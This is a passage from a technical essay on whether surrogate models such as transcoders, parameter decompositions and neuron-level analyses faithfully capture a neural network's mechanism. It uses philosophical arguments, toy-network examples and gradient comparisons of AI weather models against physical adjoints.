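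Kim raised another problem in 1992, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. He compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all are green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "jade is green" is not well supported. A scientific law must be about a kind whose observed members provide evidence about the rest, and jade is not such a kind. Kim argued that pain would not be one either if its physical basis differed between species as much as philosophers suppose.

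In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects the conclusion that such kinds are unfit for science. But Kim's argument strengthens the warning about surrogates. The group of things that compute a given function includes the target network, its surrogate and perhaps many other programs. If this group is like jade, a discovery about the surrogate's steps is evidence only about the surrogate, just as green jadeite is evidence only about jadeite.

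Kim did allow that within a single species or type of structure, each mental state could have its own physical basis, which scientists could discover. For the same reason, a surrogate with the same architecture as its target and similar training is a better guide to the target's mechanism than a decision tree is.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

One of Putnam's own examples, however, suggests that some functions have few possible mechanisms. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure, perhaps because few arrangements make a good eye. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that, in general, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell a square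 from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

Cao and Yamins were writing about brains. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) review evidence that networks trained only to recognize objects develop internal states from which researchers can predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Networks that do the task better tend to give better predictions. Early layers match early visual areas, and later layers match later ones. These matches would be a remarkable coincidence if performance placed no limits on mechanism.

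Part of the principle is true by definition. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second, so the harder task can't have more solutions. But the solutions that remain need not be more alike. When Prinz and colleagues tightened their criteria, the number of circuits that met them fell from four million to a few hundred, yet the strengths of most synapses still ranged from zero to the maximum. Similarly, the loop and the formula both solve the hardest version of the summing task, which requires the right answer for every whole number.

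Yamins and Nayebi supply part of the missing argument with theorems about networks that use ReLU or a smoother version of it. The theorems concern two ways a layer in one network can match a layer in another. In the looser match, a single linear map converts one layer's activations into the other's. In the stricter match, each unit in one layer has a partner in the other whose activation is always the same except for scale.

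Their first result is that the looser match at two neighbouring layers forces the stricter match, at the earlier of the two, for every unit the task uses. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the next layer's response at the point where the unit switches on. A linear formula can stretch or tilt that response but cannot remove the bend, so the other network must have a unit that switches on in the same place. In the exact case, the share of matched units is at least

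m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can do the task to the required accuracy. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of them have partners. If an easy task needs five, the theorem guarantees only 5%. The number m therefore serves as a measure of difficulty.

A further theorem starts from the outputs alone. If two networks match at the last layer and neither has redundant units, then their earlier layers match unit by unit too, except for rare combinations of weights. The proof works backwards one layer at a time. For a match that is only approximate, the guaranteed share of well-matched units at layer r is

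1 − e² × (Lᵣ × … × Lₛ₋₁)² / ((1 − θ)² × d)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, s, each L limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step backwards, and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched. Take a layer of 100 units, five steps from the end, with every L equal to 2 and θ at 0.9. An output mismatch of 0.01 then guarantees that about 90% of the units match. With a mismatch of 0.1 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the L values for real networks, so nobody knows how small a mismatch would have to be in practice.

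They also say that two of their assumptions need testing. Real networks may have redundant units, and training may favour the rare combinations of weights for which the theorem fails. In transformers, the unit-by-unit result holds inside the attention and MLP parts but not for the individual numbers in the residual stream. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues that fits the general idea. In networks that process their inputs step by step over time, harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike but their weights less alike.

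The theorems are less useful for the surrogates that people most want to interpret. A decision tree has no ReLU units to match. Transcoders do have units that switch on at a threshold, but they have far more features than the MLP has neurons, so some are likely to be redundant. Few of those features reappear when a transcoder is trained again from different random weights.

Cao and Yamins expect similar solutions only when two systems face similar tasks with similar resources. Researchers usually break that condition on purpose when they build readable surrogates. They limit the depth of a tree or penalize a transcoder for having many active features, while the target network learned the task without these constraints. Even if each set of constraints allowed only one solution, the two solutions could differ.

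### Narrow and broad training sets

A surrogate's task is to imitate its target on the inputs in its training set, which can be much easier than the task the target learned. In the digit networks of Beiser and colleagues, for example, only some kinds of extra images made the students recover all of the teacher's neurons. More varied inputs help only if they make different mechanisms give different outputs.

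The surrogate's size also matters. Suppose a surrogate is asked only to name the state capital for each of 10,000 American cities. It can store 10,000 answers. It could instead store each city's state and the capital of each of the 50 states, but that takes 10,050 entries, so the extra step saves no space. A perfect score on these questions would therefore be no evidence that the surrogate works out the state first.

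If we add nine more questions about each city's state, such as who its governor is, storing every answer separately takes 100,000 entries. Storing each city's state and ten facts about each state takes only 10,500. A surrogate with room for 20,000 entries can no longer store every answer separately, so it has to group the cities somehow, and grouping them by state is the obvious choice. Together, the broader set of questions and the size limit make an intermediate representation of "Texas" or "California" very likely.

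That is good evidence about how the surrogate works, but a large language model is large enough to contain both methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for the Dallas question showed both, and the small surrogate would have left out the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

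## Whether matching every intermediate state rules out a different mechanism

The summing loop and the formula n(n+1)/2 always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. This suggests requiring a surrogate to reproduce the network's state after every step as well as its final output, which would leave far fewer ways for its mechanism to differ from the network's.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting programs to explain the hope that matching every intermediate state rules out a different mechanism. There are many ways to sort a list, but two programs that must hold the same contents in memory after every operation are probably running the same algorithm. A transcoder is similarly constrained because it has one layer of simple units for each step, and its prediction must match the output of the network's layer at that step.

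A surrogate that matches every intermediate state can still use a different mechanism, for two reasons. It has to match only on its training inputs, and it may produce the right states without deriving each one from the one before. For example, a loop that adds each k to a running total and a program that computes k(k+1)/2 separately for each k both produce 1, 3, 6 and 10, but only the loop uses one total to get the next. Researchers have studied each of these problems by training transcoders on a small network whose mechanism they already knew.

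### A memorized input

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For 0.7 this gives 0.7 + 0, and for −0.7 it gives 0 + 0.7. Most numbers in the training lists were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists with a penalty on active features learned almost exactly the network's own units.

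Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the list, and λ and b are constants the transcoder learns. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. For the list p, the sum is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly writes 1 in each of the first three places. For (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), the sum is 2.9, so the feature writes 0.9 in all three places, but the correct values are 0.9, 1 and 1. The network handles each number separately and has no unit that responds to p as a whole.

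The penalty favors learning this feature. The network's own method needs three active features for p, while the memorized feature is enough by itself. If 5% of the lists are p, that saves an average of 0.1 active features per list. The saving would be negligible if p were not repeated, and it would not lower the loss without the penalty. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty and found that the amount of memorization depended on their product.

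To get the saving, the transcoder also has to keep its three ordinary features inactive on p, and Olah found that they had shifted to do this. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2) outputs zero on p and is correct when only x₁ is nonzero, but it returns 0.6 instead of 0.8 for (0.8, 0.4, 0, …). A shift like this would make the transcoder's account of ordinary inputs slightly wrong too.

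Olah measured memorization by comparing what a feature writes for p with what an ordinary feature would write:

m = ReLU(y·p/‖p‖ − max(y₁, y₂, y₃))

where y is the feature's contribution to the output. The memorized feature writes (1, 1, 1), so m = 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature writes (1, 0, 0), so the bracket is negative and m is 0. Olah calls the measure crude, but it separates the two kinds of feature here.

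It would be harder to use on a language model, because language models themselves memorize some passages. If a transcoder feature responds only to a well-known text, it may describe the network correctly, or the transcoder may have memorized the text.

### Matching the Jacobian

The memorized feature gives the right output for p but responds wrongly to small changes. If the first number rises slightly, the network raises only the first output, whereas the memorized feature raises all three. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians at p are

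| | Network | Memorized feature |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large network would be extremely expensive, so Olah estimates the penalty by nudging the input in random directions v and comparing the responses:

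E_v K ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

The constant K depends on how one draws v. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, K is 1. In the example, the directions (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average over all eight is 6, as it should be.

With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, though the ordinary features for the first three numbers stayed slightly distorted. Olah's explanation is that the Jacobian of a ReLU layer combines the input and output weights of whichever units are active. It therefore carries information about the weights but does not depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the neurons.

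A transcoder can pass this test without sharing the network's mechanism. A unit that computes ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 100. Such a unit can therefore change the transcoder's Jacobian substantially while adding little to a sparsity penalty proportional to activation. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helps considerably.

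A perfect match between an MLP's Jacobian and its transcoder's may not be desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to show one strong response for the feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles, and a transcoder that reproduced the weak responses would be copying side effects. Some of the mismatch that Shabalin and Piotrowski found may therefore be harmless.

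Olah asks readers to treat all of this like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and to put low confidence in every claim. Anyone can check that the memorized feature exists by repeating the arithmetic. It is much less certain whether Jacobian matching would work on a language model.

### A skipped step

Olah's network has only one layer, so its transcoder could go wrong within a step but could not skip one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a network with two. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes

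(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one unit:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If b is 1 instead, e falls to 0, the four units add up to 1, and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

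The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every state perfectly, but it used only eight first-layer features, which acted like a lookup table, and no second-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true. For the input above, one feature is active, and it writes the values of e and h to the first layer's output and the value of i to the second layer's output. The other four features detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. When the expression is false, two or three features are active, and their contributions add up to the correct states.

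In the transcoder's account, i comes directly from a, b, c and d, and e and h have no effect on it. But in the network, the second layer computes i from e, f, g and h.

Testing more inputs of the same kind can't reveal the error, because there are only 16 and the transcoder was trained on all of them. Testing inputs between −1 and 1 might not help either. A one-step version of the network can be written by hand as the sum of ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) and three similar units, one for each input that makes the expression true. This version gives the same i as the network for every combination of values between −1 and 1, and differs only for some inputs outside that range. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network returns 1 and the one-step version returns 0. The trained transcoder may go wrong at less extreme values, but someone who tested only inputs between −1 and 1 could miss a shortcut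 like this one.

Intervening between the layers reveals the difference in mechanism. If we run the network on the first input but set e and h to zero before the second layer receives them, the network computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and its output changes from true to false. By the transcoder's account, i should still be 1.

The intervention has to target what passes between the layers. Cross-layer transcoders exist partly because a network may build up one feature over several layers, each adding a little more of it. If so, a single transcoder feature that writes to all of those layers is a fair summary, and blocking the later layers from reading the earlier layers' contributions should not destroy the behaviour. If blocking them does destroy it, the later layers were using an intermediate result. Removing a single neuron doesn't distinguish these cases, because it may do damage in both.

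One commenter pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether the missing step mattered. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show people how the original network solved the task, and this network solved it in two steps. The difference also matters in practice to someone who wants to know what the network would do if another process changed e.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

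The study attributes the skipped step to the penalty on active features in cross-layer transcoders. For each feature, the penalty is λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where a is the feature's activation and ‖d‖ is the combined size of all the weights it writes with. If c · a is 1 and the feature writes only to its own layer, with weights of size 1, the penalty is 0.76λ. If it also writes to the next layer with weights of the same size, ‖d‖ rises to √2 and the penalty to 0.89λ. Writing to the second layer adds only 0.13λ, whereas a separate feature there would add another 0.76λ.

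An early feature that is already active can therefore produce later states with a much smaller penalty. Matching every state doesn't remove the incentive to use that feature, because the reconstruction loss measures only how closely the values at each layer match, not which features produced them.

However, the toy network does not cleanly demonstrate this cause. On average, 1.25 of its five units are active per input, while the transcoder had about two active features. The difference may arise because the researchers standardized the activations before training. Inactive units then no longer have the value zero, and the transcoder may need active features to reproduce them. The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders with the same average of two active features, and these did learn the second step. The comparison shows that a cross-layer transcoder can take a route that a per-layer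 one cannot, but the argument that training generally favours that route rests mainly on the form of the penalty.

### Evidence from language models

If the argument is right, cross-layer transcoders of language models should rely too heavily on features in early layers. The study first checked this on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together in the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers, so differences in GPT-2's activations between layers do not fully explain the imbalance.

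The researchers measured how much each layer's features contributed to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token. They used memorized passages, prompts they wrote and sentences from the internet. The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. The cumulative contribution grew steadily through the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

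Their most detailed example is the MIT License, a standard software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph for "sell" contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers moderately suppressed these features, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change worked on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which traced the answer mostly to features for particular tokens in the first two layers.

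If Gemma combines general grammar with a small memorized correction, as in the per-layer graph, it should handle a reworded licence reasonably well. But it may not if it only looks up the next word, as in the cross-layer graph. The suppression experiment is some evidence for the grammar account, because Gemma's own later layers responded sensibly in an unfamiliar text. Still, Gemma's true mechanism here is unknown, and the researchers concede that the cross-layer graph might be the correct one for the memorized licence and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

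The commenter who had asked whether the missing step mattered found the layer-by-layer contributions compelling but the licence example less so, because it might show only that this transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that missing middle-layer features was the problem, and that the penalty encouraged it. The Gemma example can't show whether the omission was a one-off or part of a general tendency. Lange said the group was working on more cases.

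Newer results support part of the prediction. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token and learns how to divide them among the layers. An even division would give each layer 10. The third layer received 13.8, more than expected for a layer that is easy to reconstruct, and the last received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give both results the same explanation as Lange's study, that training does little to discourage early features from writing to later layers.

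But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, and the middle layers generally received more features the harder they were to reconstruct. A transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained with a penalty on the number of active features also peaked at layer 16. Unlike that penalty, the one used on GPT-2 also depends on the size of a feature's output weights. The extreme concentration in the first layer may therefore be specific to GPT-2 small or to how the researchers trained its transcoder.

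Zhuo and colleagues also report a higher replacement score, 0.617 compared with 0.577 for a transcoder with the same number of active features in every layer, and interpret this as a sign of more complete circuits. But a transcoder can get a high score by skipping steps. The lookup table for the XOR network makes no reconstruction errors, so all the influence in its graph would run through features and its replacement score would be 1.

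### Changing how transcoders learn

Per-layer transcoders are the simplest fix for skipped steps because their features can't write to later layers, but they produce longer graphs. They can still learn memorized features like Olah's, so Jacobian matching or less repetitive training data would help.

Lange's group suggested several changes that would keep the cross-layer design, but hadn't tested any of them systematically. They considered one most promising: measure the size of the weights to each layer separately and add those sizes, instead of taking one combined size. In the earlier example, this raises ‖d‖ from √2 to 2. A commenter tried it on transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

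The shape of the penalty may explain why. Tanh levels off, so if it is applied to the sum of the layers' weights, the penalty for the feature that writes to two layers is 0.96λ. Writing to the second layer then adds only 0.20λ, still much less than the 0.76λ for a separate feature. Applying tanh to each layer's weights separately and then adding the results would remove this difference completely.

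A different proposal limits how many layers each feature can write to. In an 80-layer network, a full cross-layer transcoder needs 3,240 sets of output weights, while one whose features reach only five layers needs about 400. This limit would greatly reduce computation and prevent long shortcuts. It would not have helped with the XOR network, because the skipped step was in the next layer.

The group also considered penalizing large differences between layers in the number of active features, but this might add spurious features to a layer that really does little work. Rewarding features that follow the activity of actual neurons would be more direct, but then one could ask why the researcher needs a separate set of features.

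### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into parts instead of training new units to imitate its layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, in which the parts should add up to the original weights. The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in this way. That held approximately for the small networks in the study, but whether it holds for larger ones is an empirical question. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method easier to scale and better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models.

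Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c. For example, a part might read the first number in a list and write three times that number to the second position. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

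A second trained network estimates how important each part is for a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that as few parts as possible count as important. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is switched off, fully or partially.

The requirement covers combinations because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would let both count as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so under the stricter rule both must count as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

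This makes both kinds of shortcut harder. In the XOR network, the parts of the second layer would have to add up to the weights that take e, f, g and h as input. Switching all those parts off would turn i from 1 to 0 whenever the expression is true, so the method could not ignore that layer. It would also be hard to add a narrow part for one memorized input, because on other inputs that part would count as unimportant, and the output would have to stay the same whether it was on or off.

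An experiment on the language model supports the second point. When the method was given between half and four times its usual number of available parts, it still used about 6,500 to 7,000. By contrast, the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available, and a further check suggested that they were splitting old features rather than finding new ones.

The main decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. It also covered attention, which transcoders leave out. Two parts worked together across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent words, so studying one head at a time would have shown only some of the mechanism.

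The decomposition was far from a perfect match for the original model. The original's average prediction loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 when only the parts with some estimated importance were active. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed badly under a longer search for damaging combinations, with the divergence between its predictions and the original's rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160.

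Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but this is still a large failure of the property that is supposed to guarantee faithfulness. Their parts belong to the network in the sense that they add up to its weights, but the division into those particular parts comes from training, as a transcoder's features do.

### Using the neurons as they are

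The network is already divided into neurons. Researchers turned to trained features largely because many neurons respond to unrelated things, but several recent studies suggest that they gave up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that people can study most networks directly, without a second model to untangle them first.

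Anthropic published a test of the main objections in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

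Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

A circuit made of neurons would automatically include the second step of the XOR network, because i is one of the network's neurons. The researcher could still misunderstand what i does, but would know that it exists. Intermediate results spread over several neurons remain harder to find.

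Neurons also have to be few enough to study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The model sends each token through a few groups of neurons, and the 92.2% is a share of the activations in those groups only. But some of the model's neurons had several unrelated roles.

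inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

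Olah distinguishes between whether an account captures the true mechanism and whether it does so simply. He regards a lack of simplicity as the lesser problem, one that makes the mechanism harder to understand. Using neurons as the parts of the account avoids the risk that those parts are artefacts of a surrogate's training, but the account becomes harder to understand as the model gets larger.

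## Whether matching responses to change reveals what matching outputs hides

Researchers can also compare two models without matching up their internal parts. They make the same small change to both models' inputs and check whether the outputs change in the same way. Olah's Jacobian matching for transcoders relies on this idea.

Two models can have nearly identical outputs but respond very differently to a small change in input. Suppose the target returns x and the surrogate returns x + 0.01·sin(100x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the target's slope is always 1, while the surrogate's is 1 + cos(100x), which ranges from 0 to 2. Where its slope is 0, the surrogate hardly responds to a small change. A small error in the outputs guarantees a small error in the slope only if the difference between the two outputs never curves sharply as the input changes.

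### The adjoint method

Weather and ocean scientists have long studied how a forecast depends on its starting conditions. They choose one result, such as the average wind over a bay in 36 hours, and ask how much it would change for a small change in each starting value. These sensitivities make up the gradient of that result. Estimating the gradient by changing one starting value at a time would take a million extra runs for a model with a million starting values.

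The adjoint method gets the whole list by working backwards once through the forecast. Let Mₜ be the table of sensitivities of the state at step t + 1 to the state at step t, and let gₜ be the gradient of the chosen result with respect to the state at step t. Then

gₜ = Mₜᵀ gₜ₊₁

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The calculation starts from the final state, where the gradient is easy to write down, and repeats this rule until it reaches the start.

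Suppose wind blows from place A to place B. At each step A keeps its temperature, and B's new temperature is the average of the two. The chosen result is B's temperature after two steps. Its gradient at the end is 0 for A and 1 for B. One step earlier it is 0.5 for each, and at the start it is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Further back in time, the result depends more on the upwind temperature, because air that will reach B is still at A.

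In a real model the tables Mₜ depend on the state, so scientists first run the forecast forwards and then compute the gradient backwards along it. The gradient describes only the effects of small changes, and in weather forecasting it usually stops being useful after a few days. Building an adjoint for a large physical model also takes a lot of work.

Neural networks have an equivalent. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, applies the same backward rule and can continue past the weights to the inputs. Higgs (2026) describes the resulting input gradients as closely related to adjoint sensitivities. They take minutes to compute on an ordinary processor. But they describe the network, which may respond to a change quite differently from the system it imitates. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024)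 found unphysical behaviour in the gradients of two AI weather models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM.

### Four surrogates of a heated fluid

A mismatch between an AI weather model and a physical one is hard to interpret, because the two usually also differ in resolution, variables and starting data. Chen, Zhan and colleagues removed these differences in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026). They simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which fluid between a warm lower plate and a cold upper plate forms rising and sinking plumes. They trained four networks of different designs on 50 of these simulations, with the same loss and training schedule, and tested them on 20 more. The reference gradients came from the adjoint of the same simulator.

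All four networks forecast well. Over 100 steps, their average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true state, and the best network's stayed below 6%. Chen and colleagues then computed each network's gradient for the average temperature of a small region at step 20 and compared it with the reference gradient.

They used two measures. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for two unrelated ones. The relative error also takes size into account:

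‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where ĝ is the network's gradient and g is the reference.

| Network | Rank by forecast error | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

A network that ignored its input would have a gradient of zero and a relative error of 1. Three of the four had an average relative error above 1, including the second-best forecaster.

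In the example Chen and colleagues plotted, the reference gradient formed a long band well away from the chosen region, along the edge of a plume that later flowed into it. The best network reproduced this band and its gradual shrinking towards the region. The Swin Transformer's gradient had scattered patches of both signs, far too strong near the region and almost absent along much of the fluid's path. It would have misled anyone using it to learn where the region's heat came from.

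The Nusselt number, a coarser physical check, exposed the problem less clearly. It measures how much heat the fluid carries between the plates, and by this measure the Swin Transformer eventually fell behind AFNO. But a single total can't show which parts of the starting state a forecast depends on.

Gradients describe the response to tiny changes, so Chen and colleagues also tested larger ones in both the simulator and the networks. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted, which means the gradients described the networks correctly and the networks themselves responded wrongly. The ranking stayed the same at every size of change, and also for other regions and longer forecasts.

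Results from four networks on one idealized flow can't establish how often accurate forecasts come with inaccurate gradients. The best forecaster here also had the best gradients. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that some designs break up local patterns more than others. Their explanation for the mismatch itself, that training on forecast error constrains a network's gradients only indirectly, is more secure. The simulator's state consists of 24,576 numbers, but real flows probably vary in far fewer ways, so the training data contain little information about many of the possible changes to that state.

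### El Niño without a reference

For many real systems, nobody has a suitable adjoint. Chen and colleagues tried to judge the gradients of CTEFNet without one. CTEFNet is a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It uses 12 months of data on nine properties of the ocean and atmosphere to predict the sea temperature in a region of the Pacific for the next 24 months.

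They averaged the gradients over the 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and checked the result in three ways. The resulting pattern persisted when they left out individual events, including the three strongest. The network's response to larger changes matched what its gradients predicted. The pattern also agreed with what climate scientists already believe about El Niño. For instance, about nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific, stronger westerly winds and a cooler tropical North Atlantic all raised the predicted temperature.

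Only the third check compares the network with anything outside it. The Swin Transformer passed the second check in the convection experiment, although its gradients were badly wrong. But agreement with existing theory is least useful when a network has found something new, because a real discovery and a false dependence would both disagree with the theory. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

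### Cyclone Xynthia

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. James Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of a physical model to find out why its winds were so strong. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with SFNO, an AI weather model. They ran SFNO for 36 hours in six-hour steps and computed the gradient of the kinetic energy of winds over the Bay of Biscay.

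In the physical model, the winds depended most on a filament of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, inside a much larger stream of moisture from the tropics. SFNO's gradients also showed sensitivity to temperature along this stream, and an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind off Portugal. When Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting state in the direction of the gradient, the storm's winds strengthened, and the opposite change weakened them. The same changes made 20 degrees farther west, where the gradients were low, had almost no effect on the forecast.

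SFNO's peaks were weaker and its patterns coarser than the physical model's. It was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. The most important difference was that SFNO relied more on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure, than on any other variable. The physical model calculates geopotential from other variables. Changes to the starting state also affected surface pressure less in SFNO than in the physical model. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that SFNO may not link its variables consistently. They saw the same reliance on geopotential in two typhoons.

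Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the two models by eye because they used different starting data, variables and grids, so some of the differences may come from the set-up. The storm was also in SFNO's training data, but they argue that it made up too little of the data to matter, at about 0.01% of the samples. If the standard is adequacy for purpose, the gradients may well be good enough for choosing where to send a research aircraft. But they are weaker evidence that SFNO gets from moist air to strong winds by the same physical steps.

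A gradient is a linear estimate whichever model it comes from, so for long forecasts researchers still have to check SFNO's gradients against larger changes. Baño-Medina and colleagues also say that these gradients, unlike an adjoint's, don't assume that changes grow linearly. That is wrong, though using a network spares researchers from writing a separate linear version of the model.

### How tiny errors grow

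Several studies in 2026 tested for the butterfly effect, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues found missing from AI weather models trained in the usual way. Physical models predict that tiny errors first grow fast in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physical model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Some of the AI models, such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no fast growth, while others did show it. GraphCast came closest to the physical model. Its results implied a limit of about 15 days on how far ahead anyone can forecast, close to the physical model's limit of 12 to 13 days.

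The resemblance was misleading. In the physical model, the early differences appeared where it was raining, but in GraphCast they were spread evenly, like noise. Selz and Craig attribute them to rounding errors on graphics processors, which can be larger than the tiny differences they had introduced. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast it weakened. A response can therefore match in overall size for an irrelevant reason, so a test has to examine where and how it develops.

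After two days, the differences grew at similar rates in all the models, so the AI models do reproduce the slower growth that matters for ordinary forecasts.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four models that each produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. Differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. They conclude that the models do poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of differences at small scales. The evidence for this comes mainly from a version of NeuralGCM, because in the other three models the differences at a scale of 400 kilometres started out about as large as they could get.

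The same study also found that the other three models had realistic amounts of kinetic energy at each scale but did not move energy from small scales to large ones as the physical model did. This difference would not have been visible in a snapshot of the energy.

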